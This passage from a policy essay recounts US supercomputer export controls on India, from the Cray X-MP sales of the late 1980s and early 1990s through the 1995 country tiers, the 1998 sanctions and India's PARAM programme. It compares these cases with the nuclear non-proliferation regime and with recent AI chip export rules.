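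India showed some interest in a Japanese model during the deadlock, but this gave it limited leverage. In November 1986 the United States and Japan had agreed on ground rules for competing for the sale, although Washington soon complained that Japan was not following them.

Other buyers of American supercomputers also faced conditions. In May 1986 the British prime minister told parliament that Britain would discuss with the United States the conditions for using American supercomputers in academic research, according to Hansard's *London University Computer*. Milhollin writes that every Cray exported to a developed country or NATO ally had a security plan. But the United States asked for stricter terms from India than from these buyers, and offered it a weaker machine than India wanted.

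On March 25, 1987, the American ambassador handed Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi a letter from President Reagan (National Security Archive, 1987). Reagan wrote that the December agreements provided "a satisfactory base for the export of a supercomputer to India", but he did not name a model. The letter also covered the launch of an Indian satellite, American technology for the Light Combat Aircraft, the war in Afghanistan and Pakistan's nuclear programme.

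Two days later *The New York Times* reported that the computer on offer was less powerful than the one India had requested. An Indian official told Reuters that, if this was true, the Americans "have not been sensitive to Indian concerns".

India had asked for the Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors, but the United States would release only the single-processor X-MP/14. In December the head of India's computer development programme had said that India would not take machines the Americans were throwing away. The following October, days before Gandhi was due in Washington, India settled for the smaller model. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, Cray had sold the X-MP/14 only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. The two governments signed one agreement for the $20 million sale and another with guidelines for future computer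 exports to India.

Gandhi replied to Reagan that month, welcoming the sale as a milestone but adding, "We hope it will be upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements" (National Security Archive, 1987). On November 12 a member of parliament asked why India was buying an inferior computer. The minister, Natwar Singh, told the Rajya Sabha (1987) that the X-MP/14 "meets India's needs" and had the same technology and processors as the larger X-MP/24, though less capacity. The Americans did not consider the larger model "releasable".

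These two statements are not quite consistent. A minister defending a purchase has a reason to make it sound good, so Gandhi's letter is probably the better guide to what the government thought. Singh also said the two governments would consult regularly so that exports would keep up with new technology and India's growing abilities. India seems to have accepted the X-MP/14 partly because it expected something better to follow.

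### A computer with one permitted job

The X-MP/14 went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. Milhollin, who opposed selling supercomputers to India, thought this one was fairly easy to supervise. It ran a single program and received one kind of data, so an audit would readily show any other use.

The supervision was still close. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reported that the computer had been under direct US security until 1994 and that the United States had blocked the use of Crays for space and nuclear research. According to Geospatial World, a trade publication, the Americans had appointed a gatekeeper who closely monitored the centre's visitors and the jobs they ran. This is compatible with the reports that India had won its point about American operators, since a gatekeeper does not operate the computer, but it is hard to see the arrangement as much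 of a victory for Indian sovereignty.

The restrictions affected some research with civilian uses. India's space agency was developing a radar to image the ground from aircraft, and the agency's mainframe took 12 to 18 hours to process one scene. The gatekeeper effectively ruled out the Cray, so the agency had to look elsewhere for more computing power.

In May 1992 the *Times of India* reported that Indian defence scientists had also been turned away when they wanted to use the weather centre's computer for "urgent calculations" on the Light Combat Aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. This account comes second-hand from a *Washington Post* article, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993). Cray officials cited the incident as proof that the safeguards worked, while the Indian press complained of "American highhandedness". Both sides could accept the same facts,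 since engineers will probably resent a safeguard that stops them from using a computer their own government has paid for.

The refusal was awkward because the United States had agreed to supply the engines for the same aircraft, but it was much easier to justify for the missiles.

### The second Cray

Around 1990 Cray built another X-MP, serial number 1205, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. It was worth $10 million. The Bush administration could not decide how to ensure that nobody used it for nuclear weapons or missiles. The State and Commerce departments favoured such supercomputer exports, while the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency resisted them.

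As the Soviet bloc fell apart, American officials had also come to worry less about Soviet spies and more about the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 1990 the administration launched a programme that required exporters to apply for a licence whenever the Commerce Department told them that a product might be meant for such weapons or for missiles. That year the department also set three performance thresholds for supercomputers, each for a different group of countries.

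The institute was much harder to supervise than the weather centre. Many researchers would use its computer for many purposes, and some of them worked on rocket fuel and the stresses on rocket bodies. This research could have military value, because India's first intermediate-range missile, launched in 1989, had used a solid-fuel rocket from the civilian space programme. Inspectors would have struggled to tell permitted work from forbidden work because, as Milhollin points out, calculating airflow around an aircraft's nose is basically the same as calculating it around a missile's.

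American officials knew about a similar problem at home. According to minutes released by the CIA (1985), the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, told a government meeting that proposed security measures for remote terminals at supercomputer facilities were impractical because there were too many of them. It suggested instead protecting the computers through which users connected.

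The US government proposed stationing Cray representatives at the institute in Bangalore. India balked, according to a trade newsletter that Halan (1993) posted as *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*.

India could at least find out what counted against it. The Commerce Department had published five criteria for judging a country's record on nuclear proliferation:

- whether it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty;
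- whether all its nuclear activities were under international inspection;
- whether it had a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States;
- whether its public statements and policies supported non-proliferation;
- whether it generally cooperated on the issue.

According to Milhollin, India met none of the conditions. The first two were clear enough, unlike the "higher-than-normal" diversion risk that put five countries on the November 2026 chip list. But India could not have met those two without giving up its nuclear policy, which its government was not willing to do for a computer. Officials would still have had plenty of discretion over the last two.

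India pulled out of the deal in December 1992. Three months later the computer was still at Cray's factory in Wisconsin, where staff used it to test spare parts for other machines. Cray could not find another buyer for the computer, which relied on 11-year-old technology. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, instead reported in 1998 that a performance limit the United States imposed in 1991 had forced Cray to abandon the sale. Auerbach's account is more convincing because it appeared within months of the deal's collapse and quotes Cray's director of international trade affairs.

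The popular version is therefore more accurate about the second computer than the first. The United States never formally refused, but a two-year delay can have much the same effect as a refusal when the product is going out of date.

### What the delay achieved

Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the affair "a horror story" that hurt both American companies and the effort to stop nuclear proliferation. By then India had built PARAM, a supercomputer made of many small processors, and the United States had no say over its use. India could use its own computers for nuclear calculations or sell the machines to countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya. Auerbach does not report any sale to those three.

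Milhollin drew the opposite conclusion. He said the fact that India had been forced to develop its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy". He argued that India's ability to build one did not mean the United States should sell it a more powerful machine, and compared such a sale to selling an assault rifle to somebody who can make a pistol.

You can reasonably refuse to sell someone a rifle even if they will get one anyway, because you do not want to contribute to what they do with it. The United States had the same right to stay out of India's weapons programme, but this comparison does not establish that its refusal slowed the programme. That depends on how useful the Cray would have been and how soon India could find a substitute.

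Supercomputers reduce the number of physical tests that weapons designers need. Designers use them to calculate the shock wave and chain reaction in a proposed weapon, then explode a real one and use the results to correct the calculations. According to the Energy Department, American designers needed about 180 tests for the high-explosive part of a nuclear weapon in 1955 and fewer than five by around 1990. Milhollin accepted that a country could build its first atomic bomb without a supercomputer, but he was more worried about smaller warheads, long-range missiles and hydrogen bombs. In May 1989 the director of the CIA had told Congress that India appeared to be working on a hydrogen bomb.

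A Cray could have been useful to Indian weapons designers, but they had results from only one nuclear test, which would have given them little to check their simulations against. The Cray might have helped them more with missiles, since engineers can test many parts of a missile without a nuclear explosion.

Some evidence suggests that Indian computers did not fully replace American ones. India's main nuclear research centre had built its own parallel computers, but in 1996 the head of its computer division said it still needed a Cray for high-speed jobs. The parallel computers would have needed modifications for that work. This suggests that the restrictions hindered the centre's work somewhat, though the official did not say whether the jobs were related to weapons.

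The delay was also fairly short. *Made in America?* (1998), in The Washington Post, reported American officials as saying that Digital Equipment Corporation, another US company, shipped a supercomputer to the Indian Institute of Science in 1996. That was about six years after Cray built number 1205 and less than four years after India gave up on it. India carried out nuclear tests in 1998. These dates don't show whether India would have been ready sooner with the Cray, and the timing of a nuclear test is partly a political decision.

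Refusing a sale can also make secret work harder to detect. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes a similar dispute over selling a Cray for use by Israeli universities. The Energy Department first opposed the sale, then supported it while opposing the sale of smaller machines, because it thought scientists working on a bomb would be less likely to be caught on smaller in-house computers. Another official thought safeguards were impossible when so many people had access. If the Energy Department was right, a supervised Cray in Bangalore might have been less useful for weapons work than its speed suggested, because the scientists with the most to hide would have avoided it.

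The refusal probably made some advanced military research slower and more expensive for a few years, a much smaller benefit than keeping India from developing the weapons. The commercial loss was also modest. Cray had already exported about 100 supercomputers to allies and other developed countries, so one lost sale mattered little, although it did help to create a competitor.

### Why India accepted conditions in 1987 but not in 1992

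When India withdrew from the Bangalore deal, the weather centre's computer was still under US security, and it stayed that way until 1994. India had therefore not rejected American conditions altogether. It must have withdrawn mainly because of what it would have had to accept at the institute and what it would have received in return.

The conditions at the weather centre mostly kept other people away from a single computer that had one job and that the forecasters could use as they liked. An Indian official could accept those conditions and still object to an arrangement at a university under which representatives of a foreign company would have watched academics do their ordinary research.

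The machine on offer to India had also become outdated. The X-MP/14 was weaker than the model India wanted, but few countries had a comparable machine, and Gandhi expected an upgrade. Five years later the United States was still arguing about an X-MP, which most institutions no longer wanted. The regular consultations that Singh had described to parliament were supposed to prevent this.

India also had better alternatives by 1992. In 1987 its only other option was Japan, which was coordinating with Washington, but by 1992 it had PARAM. Lisa Kjaer, Cray's director of international trade affairs, said that the Cray was a superior product but "not superior enough to overcome" India's anger about giving up control over its use. Kjaer's employer blamed Washington for the lost sale, but the explanation is plausible. It also raises doubt about how willingly India agreed to the terms in 1987. India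 probably felt some of the same anger when it signed, and it signed partly because it needed the computer and could not easily get one elsewhere.

Need was only part of the reason for the agreement, though. Indian officials had negotiated the safeguards themselves and had apparently persuaded the Americans to drop the two demands that India disliked most. The dispute over the second computer was largely within the US government, so an Indian concession might not have ended it.

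The purpose of the conditions had changed as well. In the mid-1980s the Americans worried about India's own weapons, but they also wanted to keep the technology from the Soviet Union. India could promise to protect a supplier's secrets from another country without admitting that it was a danger itself, much as Austria and Switzerland did with goods from COCOM countries. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the safeguards were meant to stop India from using the computer for its own weapons. India denied having a nuclear weapons programme, so it would have had to accept inspectors whose main task was to check whether that denial was true.

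Relations had also worsened. In May 1992, the month of the report about the defence scientists, the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency over its purchase of Soviet rocket engine technology, as The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) recounts. The Bangalore deal collapsed seven months later, in December. No published Indian document from that month explains the decision, so these reasons are hard to rank. PARAM probably mattered most, because without it India would have had to choose between accepting American conditions and leaving the institute without a supercomputer.

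## The four country tiers for computers from 1995, and the nuclear comparison

American officials spent two years arguing over one computer for Bangalore. In October 1995 President Clinton announced a scheme that settled most such cases in advance. It put every country into one of four tiers, which determined how powerful a computer its buyers could get without a licence. The scheme is the closest precedent for the AI Diffusion Rule. Because the 1995 scheme ran for years and BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, the earlier scheme offers better evidence on the complaint that tiers treat countries unequally.

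### How the tiers worked

Officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating combines the maximum speeds of a machine's processors and, like today's TPP, gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, points out that a computer's real speed depends on the task. A rating of 10,000 MTOPS means ten billion operations per second, while a single H100 can perform about 67 trillion on 64-bit numbers, several thousand times as many.

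The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put the tiers into force in January 1996. The bureau, which later became BIS, invited comments only after the rule took effect, as BIS did again in November 2026.

| Tier | Examples | Computers that needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Turkey, Japan, Mexico, Australia | None |
| 2 | Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
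| 3 | India, Pakistan, China, Russia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Estonia | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons users, above 7,000 for civilians |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Practically all |

The middle tiers were less strict than the table suggests. Officials generally approved applications for the second tier and for civilian buyers in the third, so the licence mainly gave them a chance to check the buyer. They reviewed applications for military buyers in the third tier case by case, and generally refused those for the fourth tier.

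India was in the third tier, and the rule gave the example of a seller sending a 5,000-MTOPS graphics workstation to a civilian there, which required no licence. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies exported 19 high-performance computers to India without a licence. This was a considerable improvement for Indian civilians after the disputes over safeguards for the Crays.

### How Washington placed countries

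According to GAO, officials used six criteria to assign a country to a tier:

- evidence of weapons programmes or other activities that threatened US security;
- membership of non-proliferation and export control agreements;
- the quality of its own export controls, including the risk of diversion;
- its overall relations with the United States;
- any United Nations sanctions;
- its record in earlier licence cases.

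India's placement followed fairly directly from the first two criteria, since it had an uninspected nuclear programme and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Overall relations with the United States are a more doubtful criterion, because a friendly country can still lose control of a computer. But Israel, one of Washington's closest partners, shared the third tier with Pakistan, so officials evidently did not place countries by friendship alone.

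Some placements are harder to defend. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that a country could be in the third tier because of its region, whatever its own conduct. That may explain Jordan's placement, but it cannot explain that of Andorra, which lies between France and Spain, both in the first tier. The rule also listed Laos in both the second and third tiers. The drafters had to place every country that the president's announcement had not mentioned, and they do not seem to have looked closely at each one.

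Officials had less evidence for the performance limits than for the country list. They relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control. They could not explain to GAO why they had set the limit for military users at 2,000. The Pentagon did not assess the threat because nobody had asked it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how other countries could use such machines to design nuclear weapons, but the Commerce Department said this information had played no part in the decision.

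### The Russian laboratories

The third tier's two limits worked only if sellers could tell military buyers from civilian ones, because the scheme left that judgement to them. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained several American supercomputers. Silicon Graphics, a Californian manufacturer, had sold them without a licence to the Chelyabinsk-70 nuclear weapons laboratory.

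Silicon Graphics said its Russian customers had told it the computers were for environmental science. It had not recognised the laboratory under its official name. But Johnston reports that the laboratory's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives, and that the Commerce Department had listed it in a directory of Russian military sites. Milhollin, the campaigner who had opposed selling Crays to India, called the new arrangement a "dishonor system" that rewarded exporters for not looking. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the company eventually pleaded guilty to two felony charges and paid $1 million in criminal fines.

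A second laboratory, Arzamas-16, obtained computers from an IBM subsidiary. The Bureau of Export Administration announced the subsidiary's penalty in *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998). McLoughlin and Fergusson write that after two years of negotiations Russia moved 16 IBM machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

These cases exposed a weakness in the check on individual buyers. Russia's tier was already suitably cautious. Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that applied to the whole third tier, so even a bank in Mumbai came under closer supervision because of what two Russian laboratories had done. Exporters now had to give ten days' notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and American officials had to visit each machine after delivery.

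The visits could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but rarely how it was being used. Laboratory officials told GAO that users could easily hide this. Britain, France and Germany did not let American officials make the checks, but made them themselves and sent Washington the results.

### How the limits lost their meaning

Ordinary computers soon passed the limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists processors on sale that October. A single AMD Athlon, a chip for personal computers, reached 2,130 MTOPS, which was above the military limit. An Intel Pentium III Xeon reached 1,283, and a server with eight of them reached 8,983. That exceeded the original civilian limit of 7,000, which Washington had raised to 12,300 that summer.

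The US government argued that it could not control computers that were so widely available. GAO was not fully convinced. Eight-processor machines had only just come onto the market, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help to upgrade them. American companies and their partners also dominated the world market, so most of the supply that the government said it could not control was American. Japan and Germany, which the government cited as rival sources, had their own export controls.

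Buyers could also link small computers into clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that builders had reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts, when the third tier's limit for a single machine was 28,000. The report shows a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to operate than to build, so they were not perfect substitutes for supercomputers. Still, a limit on single machines could not stop anyone from buying several. The Diffusion Rule's caps partly addressed this by counting a country's total computing power in controlled chips.

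Washington raised the limits again and again:

| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 civilian limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Tier abolished | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Tier abolished | 190,000 |

The civilian limit for countries like India rose about 27-fold in just over six years. From August 2000 the same limit applied to military users, but sales to weapons programmes and certain military users still needed a licence.

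These increases followed the market. In a 1999 report to Congress, the president conceded that computers at every level had significant military uses, but did not include the assessment the law required of how those uses would affect American security. GAO's *Export Controls*, a later review, similarly criticized the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. There is a reasonable case for dropping a control that no longer works. But if an Indian official had asked why 7,000 MTOPS was dangerous in June 1999 and 12,000 was safe in August, the explanation would have been Intel's product plans, not anything India had done since testing nuclear weapons the year before.

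In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration concluded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware", according to IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*. The administration kept the remaining controls because the 1997 law required them, but it merged the second tier into the first. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) explained that the second-tier countries "do not pose proliferation or security threats to the United States." These countries included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, four of the five that BIS singled out in November 2026. The fifth, Brazil, had already moved to the first tier in 1999.

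In April 2006, a US rule replaced MTOPS with a new measure of computer speed (Federal Register, 2006). The rule also moved Bulgaria between the first and third tiers, so those two tiers were still in use.

### The sanctions of 1998

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. US law required sanctions, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan Sanctions and Other Measures* (1998) wrote into the regulations that November, although officials had applied the main restrictions since June. The United States refused both countries almost anything it controlled for nuclear or missile reasons, and added Indian and Pakistani government bodies, companies and military organisations to the Entity List.

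The rules for computers were less strict. Officials would presume denial for machines above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was on the list, but they would consider other Indian and Pakistani applications case by case. An Indian university that wanted a powerful computer could still get a licence, but officials no longer presumed approval. By December 1999 exporters could use the general licence exemption for computers going to India, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2003).

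The tests made computers more dangerous in Indian hands. In a study completed in June 1998, the Energy Department concluded that a fast computer's value to a weapons programme depends largely on whether the programme has good test data. The department thought India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The sanctions were therefore more clearly connected to risk than most of the limits they supplemented. Naming particular buyers was also fairer to the rest of India than tightening the limits for the whole tier would have been.

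However, the law behind the sanctions applied only to "non-nuclear weapon states". China was in the same tier as India and had tested a nuclear weapon as recently as July 1996, but it did not face these sanctions because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized it as a nuclear weapon state.

### A treaty that also ranks states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, divides states into two classes. A state that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, is a nuclear-weapon state and may keep its weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspections to verify that it has not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

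This inequality is much starker than that of the computer tiers, but the treaty has a better claim to acceptance in several respects. Its members agreed to join, more than 180 of them by 1998, and they may leave on three months' notice. The treaty also requires the nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, and all members to help one another with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear uses. The United States made no comparable promise to the countries in its third tier, so it could refuse them a computer without owing them any help with weather forecasting or medicine.

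A fixed date also prevents favouritism, since officials in Washington or Moscow can't reclassify a state because relations have improved. But the date doesn't measure how responsibly a government behaves, and no later conduct can change a state's status. The best defence of the 1967 cutoff is that each additional nuclear power adds to the danger, so the treaty had to limit the number somewhere.

That defence does not carry over easily to computers, because a country can have nuclear electricity without nuclear weapons, but a country without fast computers loses their civilian uses as well as their military ones. Limits on computers therefore need to match the risk more closely.

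### Jaswant Singh's charge and the reply to it

India took part in the treaty negotiations but refused to sign. After India's 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, who was advising the prime minister and became foreign minister that December, defended them in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an essay in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. He accused the five powers of keeping nuclear security for themselves and their allies. He argued that the treaty's members had made this division permanent in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely without setting a date for disarmament. He also asked why deterrence should be stabilising for the five but dangerous for India, which bordered nuclear-armed China and had no ally's nuclear weapons to protect it.

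Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, replied in the same journal the following year. He argued that accepting India as a nuclear-weapon state would break faith with countries that could have built the bomb and had chosen not to. Brazil, one of those countries, had joined the treaty only in September 1998. If India had won that status by testing, Brazilians could reasonably have wondered what they had gained from their restraint.

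The comparison with apartheid is also flawed because Black South Africans did not choose their legal status and could not change it, while most countries in the treaty's lower class had accepted theirs. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. But Talbott's reply does not answer the whole charge. Countries that signed in exchange for progress on disarmament could complain that the five had been slow to deliver it. And India, which never signed, had not consented to the classification that exposed it to sanctions.

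### The exemption of 2008

Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless international inspectors had access to all its nuclear facilities. India could not meet this condition without opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

On September 6, 2008, the group exempted India from the condition. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. It also promised to continue its pause in nuclear testing and to follow the group's export guidelines. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. The group's 45 members decided by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to agree.

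The case for exempting India rested partly on its good record of not passing nuclear technology to others, unlike Pakistan, where the scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the United States had also pressed for the exemption because it wanted closer relations with India, partly as a counterweight to China. The exemption named only India. Under a general rule, every state outside the treaty would have known which steps would earn the same treatment, and refusing Pakistan would have been easier to justify. The United Arab Emirates' chip deal of 2026 had the same defect, because it made terms for one country without setting a general rule.

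### What separates fair sorting from arbitrary sorting

Different treatment is unavoidable if countries pose different risks. These cases suggest three tests for deciding when it is defensible:

- **Stated criteria.** A government should be able to find out why it is in its tier, in enough detail to dispute a mistake.
- **Relevance to risk.** The criteria should concern the danger that the control is meant to reduce.
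- **A way up.** A country that removes the reason for its classification should be able to move, by steps that are open to others in the same position.

A supplier might worry that published criteria would help smugglers or expose intelligence about them, but it could keep its sources secret and still tell a government that, for example, its customs service inspects too few shipments. The second test also leaves some room for friendship, because a government on good terms with Washington may be quicker to help trace a missing computer. In that case, the relevant criterion is the help rather than the friendship.

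The nuclear treaty easily passes the first test, because its cutoff is a date that anyone can check, but it does poorly on the other two. Most of the six criteria of 1995 concerned risk, although Andorra's tier suggests that officials applied them carelessly. By the end, the numerical limits had little connection to danger.

Countries could move to a higher tier under the 1995 scheme, and several did. Brazil reached the first tier less than a year after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which fits the criterion on membership of such agreements. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic moved up in July 1999, four months after they joined NATO. Estonia, Lithuania, Latvia, Romania and Bulgaria also left the third tier, and all five joined NATO in 2004. These countries were improving their export controls as well as changing their alliances, so it is hard to say which mattered more to Washington.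 India was still in the third tier in 2001. It could not have joined the treaty, as Brazil did, without giving up its nuclear weapons, and it could not join NATO.

The Diffusion Rule treated members of the European Union less consistently than the 1996 rule did. Its list of 18 favoured partners included ten EU members and left out the other 17, whereas the 1996 rule had put all 15 countries then in the EU in the first tier. Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal therefore had unlimited access to American computers in 1996 but were not among the favoured partners of 2025.

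BIS stated its criteria, but a Portuguese official could not have used them to work out why Spain qualified and Portugal did not. The requirement for an "ecosystem" that would serve American and allied interests is especially hard to apply. The criteria's connection to risk is also weak. Goods cross the border between Spain and Portugal without customs checks, so someone who wanted to divert chips from Lisbon could have obtained them in Madrid. EU members enforce export controls through national authorities, and some are better equipped than others. If that was why BIS treated members differently, it could have told the weaker authorities what to improve.

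The rule offered a cooperative government a doubled cap, which was still far less than a favoured partner could have. Poland had spent the 1990s meeting the conditions for the top tier of an earlier American list, but in 2025 it was below the top tier of the next one.

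## Whether refusal produces independent capability

Willard Workman and Gary Milhollin drew opposite lessons from the failed sale of a second Cray to India, but agreed that American policy had pushed India into building its own supercomputers. The complaint about common safety depends on a similar claim, because export controls can split AI development only if countries that doubt their chip supply make their own chips or find another supplier.

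It is easy to find countries that built a machine after someone refused to sell them one. To show that the refusal caused them to build it, you have to estimate what they would have built if the sale had gone through. Sometimes the refusal may have changed only the date, the budget or the number of customers.

### Why a threat may be enough

Countries may also react before anyone refuses them anything. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains that international networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where others already have. Most banks, for example, arrange international transfers through one messaging service, SWIFT. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut other countries off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. TSMC's factories are such a hub for AI chips.

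States that merely fear being cut off from a network may try to leave it or reshape it. In 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer. It lifted the ban within months, but Farrell and Newman write that the ban appears to have made Beijing seriously reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

Farrell and Newman's theory also gives a reason to expect little change. Countries stay in a network as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and a rival network is of little use until many others have joined it. Farrell and Newman mostly studied finance and the internet, and they do not predict exactly how rivals will respond. Fear of a cut-off can explain why a government wants independence, but the government still needs the money, skills and parts to achieve it.

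### Copies, alternatives and assembled systems

Governments and journalists call very different machines home-built. The Soviet Union's main computers of the 1970s were copies of an American design. China's BeiDou navigation satellites have their own design and provide an alternative to the American system. India built its PARAM system from foreign processors.

A country that copies foreign hardware can run the original's software, but it can't start until the original appears. A country that assembles a system from bought parts decides who uses it and for what, but it still depends on someone to sell it the parts. Designing an alternative at home can remove both kinds of dependence, but few countries can afford it.

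### How India built PARAM

In 1987 the Indian government decided to build a supercomputer, and in August 1988 it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to do it. According to Patnaik's mid-1990s chapter *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, C-DAC had three years and 375 million rupees to deliver a machine with a peak speed of 1,000 megaflops. A megaflop is a million calculations per second on numbers with decimal places. India's mainframes at the time peaked at less than 10 megaflops.

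*Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019), a set of C-DAC's own slides, gives the programme's budget as 300 million rupees. *High tech competition* (Down To Earth, 1993) puts the spending higher, at 370 million, and the price of an advanced Cray at up to 300 million. On either figure, the whole programme cost India about as much as one or two top American machines.

Cray's computers of the 1980s relied on a few very fast, specially built processors. C-DAC instead linked 256 small ones, called transputers, from the British company Inmos. Transputers had built-in connections for exchanging data with their neighbours, so many of them could work on one problem together. In a weather forecast, for example, each could calculate the conditions over one patch of the map and send the results from the patch's edges to the processors handling adjacent patches.

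C-DAC's staff started with very little knowledge of the field, but they had a 64-processor prototype in about two years and delivered the full machine, the PARAM 8000, in the summer of 1991, on time and within budget. Patnaik estimates that this machine and its successor took more than 300 person-years of work and more than a million lines of software, and adds that "only the chips were imported". This was a fair boast, but India could not make the chips itself.

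The PARAM 8000 met its target on paper. Each processor had a peak speed of 4.25 megaflops, so the whole machine reached

256 × 4.25 = 1,088 megaflops

In real applications it ran at between 100 and 200 megaflops, or roughly 9 to 18 percent of its peak. Parallel computers slow down when their processors have to wait for data from one another, and users had to rewrite programs designed for a single fast processor.

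By early 1992 C-DAC considered the transputer too weak. For the next model, the PARAM 8600, it added a processor from the American company Intel, and 16 of these units could do about as much useful work as the 256 transputers. The programme had grown out of a dispute with Washington, but within two years of its first delivery it was relying on American processors.

One Indian laboratory did design a chip of its own, but it gained much more speed by importing a better processor. ANURAG, a defence research group, built a parallel computer called PACE around processors from the American company Motorola. Its engineers then designed an arithmetic chip that raised the speed of each processor from 0.33 to 0.75 megaflops. When ANURAG later switched to a newer imported processor, each one reached 4.5 megaflops.

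### How much of PARAM came from refusal

India accepted the smaller Cray in October 1987, ten months before C-DAC existed. The second Cray sale did not fall through until December 1992, more than a year after C-DAC had delivered the PARAM 8000. These dates do not fit the usual story, repeated in C-DAC's own slides, that the United States denied India a supercomputer and India responded by founding C-DAC.

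According to Business Standard, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi asked for a parallel-processing project in 1986 or 1987, when India was still negotiating with Washington or had only just received its offer. Patnaik attributes the project to delays in getting the Cray and a firm belief that Indian scientists could develop the technology themselves. If that is right, PARAM was partly a response to uncertainty about a sale that eventually went through, much as one would expect from Farrell and Newman's argument.

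India would probably have had parallel computers even without the dispute with Washington. The National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore started a project in 1986 and had a four-processor machine, Flosolver, working that year. Its engineers wanted more speed than their old mainframe offered, and they were following similar work abroad. India's telecoms research centre signed a contract for another parallel computer in February 1988. The dispute probably gave C-DAC a larger budget, a tighter deadline and more political attention.

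Refusal seems to have mattered most to nuclear and defence scientists. Martin and Raghuram report that the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, and ANURAG built their own machines because the United States had blocked the use of Crays for such work. The nuclear laboratory talked to C-DAC about a faster computer but, according to Patnaik, decided to build one itself because the programme was vulnerable. It used standard boards with Intel processors, which an Indian company supplied. The users the United States most wanted to stop therefore had some of the strongest reasons to find a substitute.

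### What Indian users bought when they could choose

C-DAC had sold 20 PARAMs in India and four abroad by October 1993, according to Down To Earth. Two of the exports went to a computer design institute in Russia and the others to universities in Canada and Germany. In 1996, Martin and Raghuram counted 30 sales in total, still including only four exports, while Business Standard gave a total of 32. These sales were respectable for a new government laboratory but posed little threat to American manufacturers.

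By then Washington had relaxed its controls and Cray was looking for Indian customers again. The national weather forecasting centre, which already had a Cray X-MP, planned to buy a newer Cray after trying its forecasting program on three Indian machines, including C-DAC's PARAM. A former C-DAC engineer who had worked on the PARAM version said that its results were inexact and its performance unstable. C-DAC's director replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. The engineer now worked for Cray's parent company and the director had PARAMs to sell, so the forecasters' preference for another Cray is better evidence than either man's account.

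Some Indian scientists thought the return of American machines was dangerous. C. K. Raju, who had worked at C-DAC, feared that laboratories with new Crays would neglect their own designs and that the United States would then refuse them the next model. C-DAC had already lost several important engineers to Cray's parent company.

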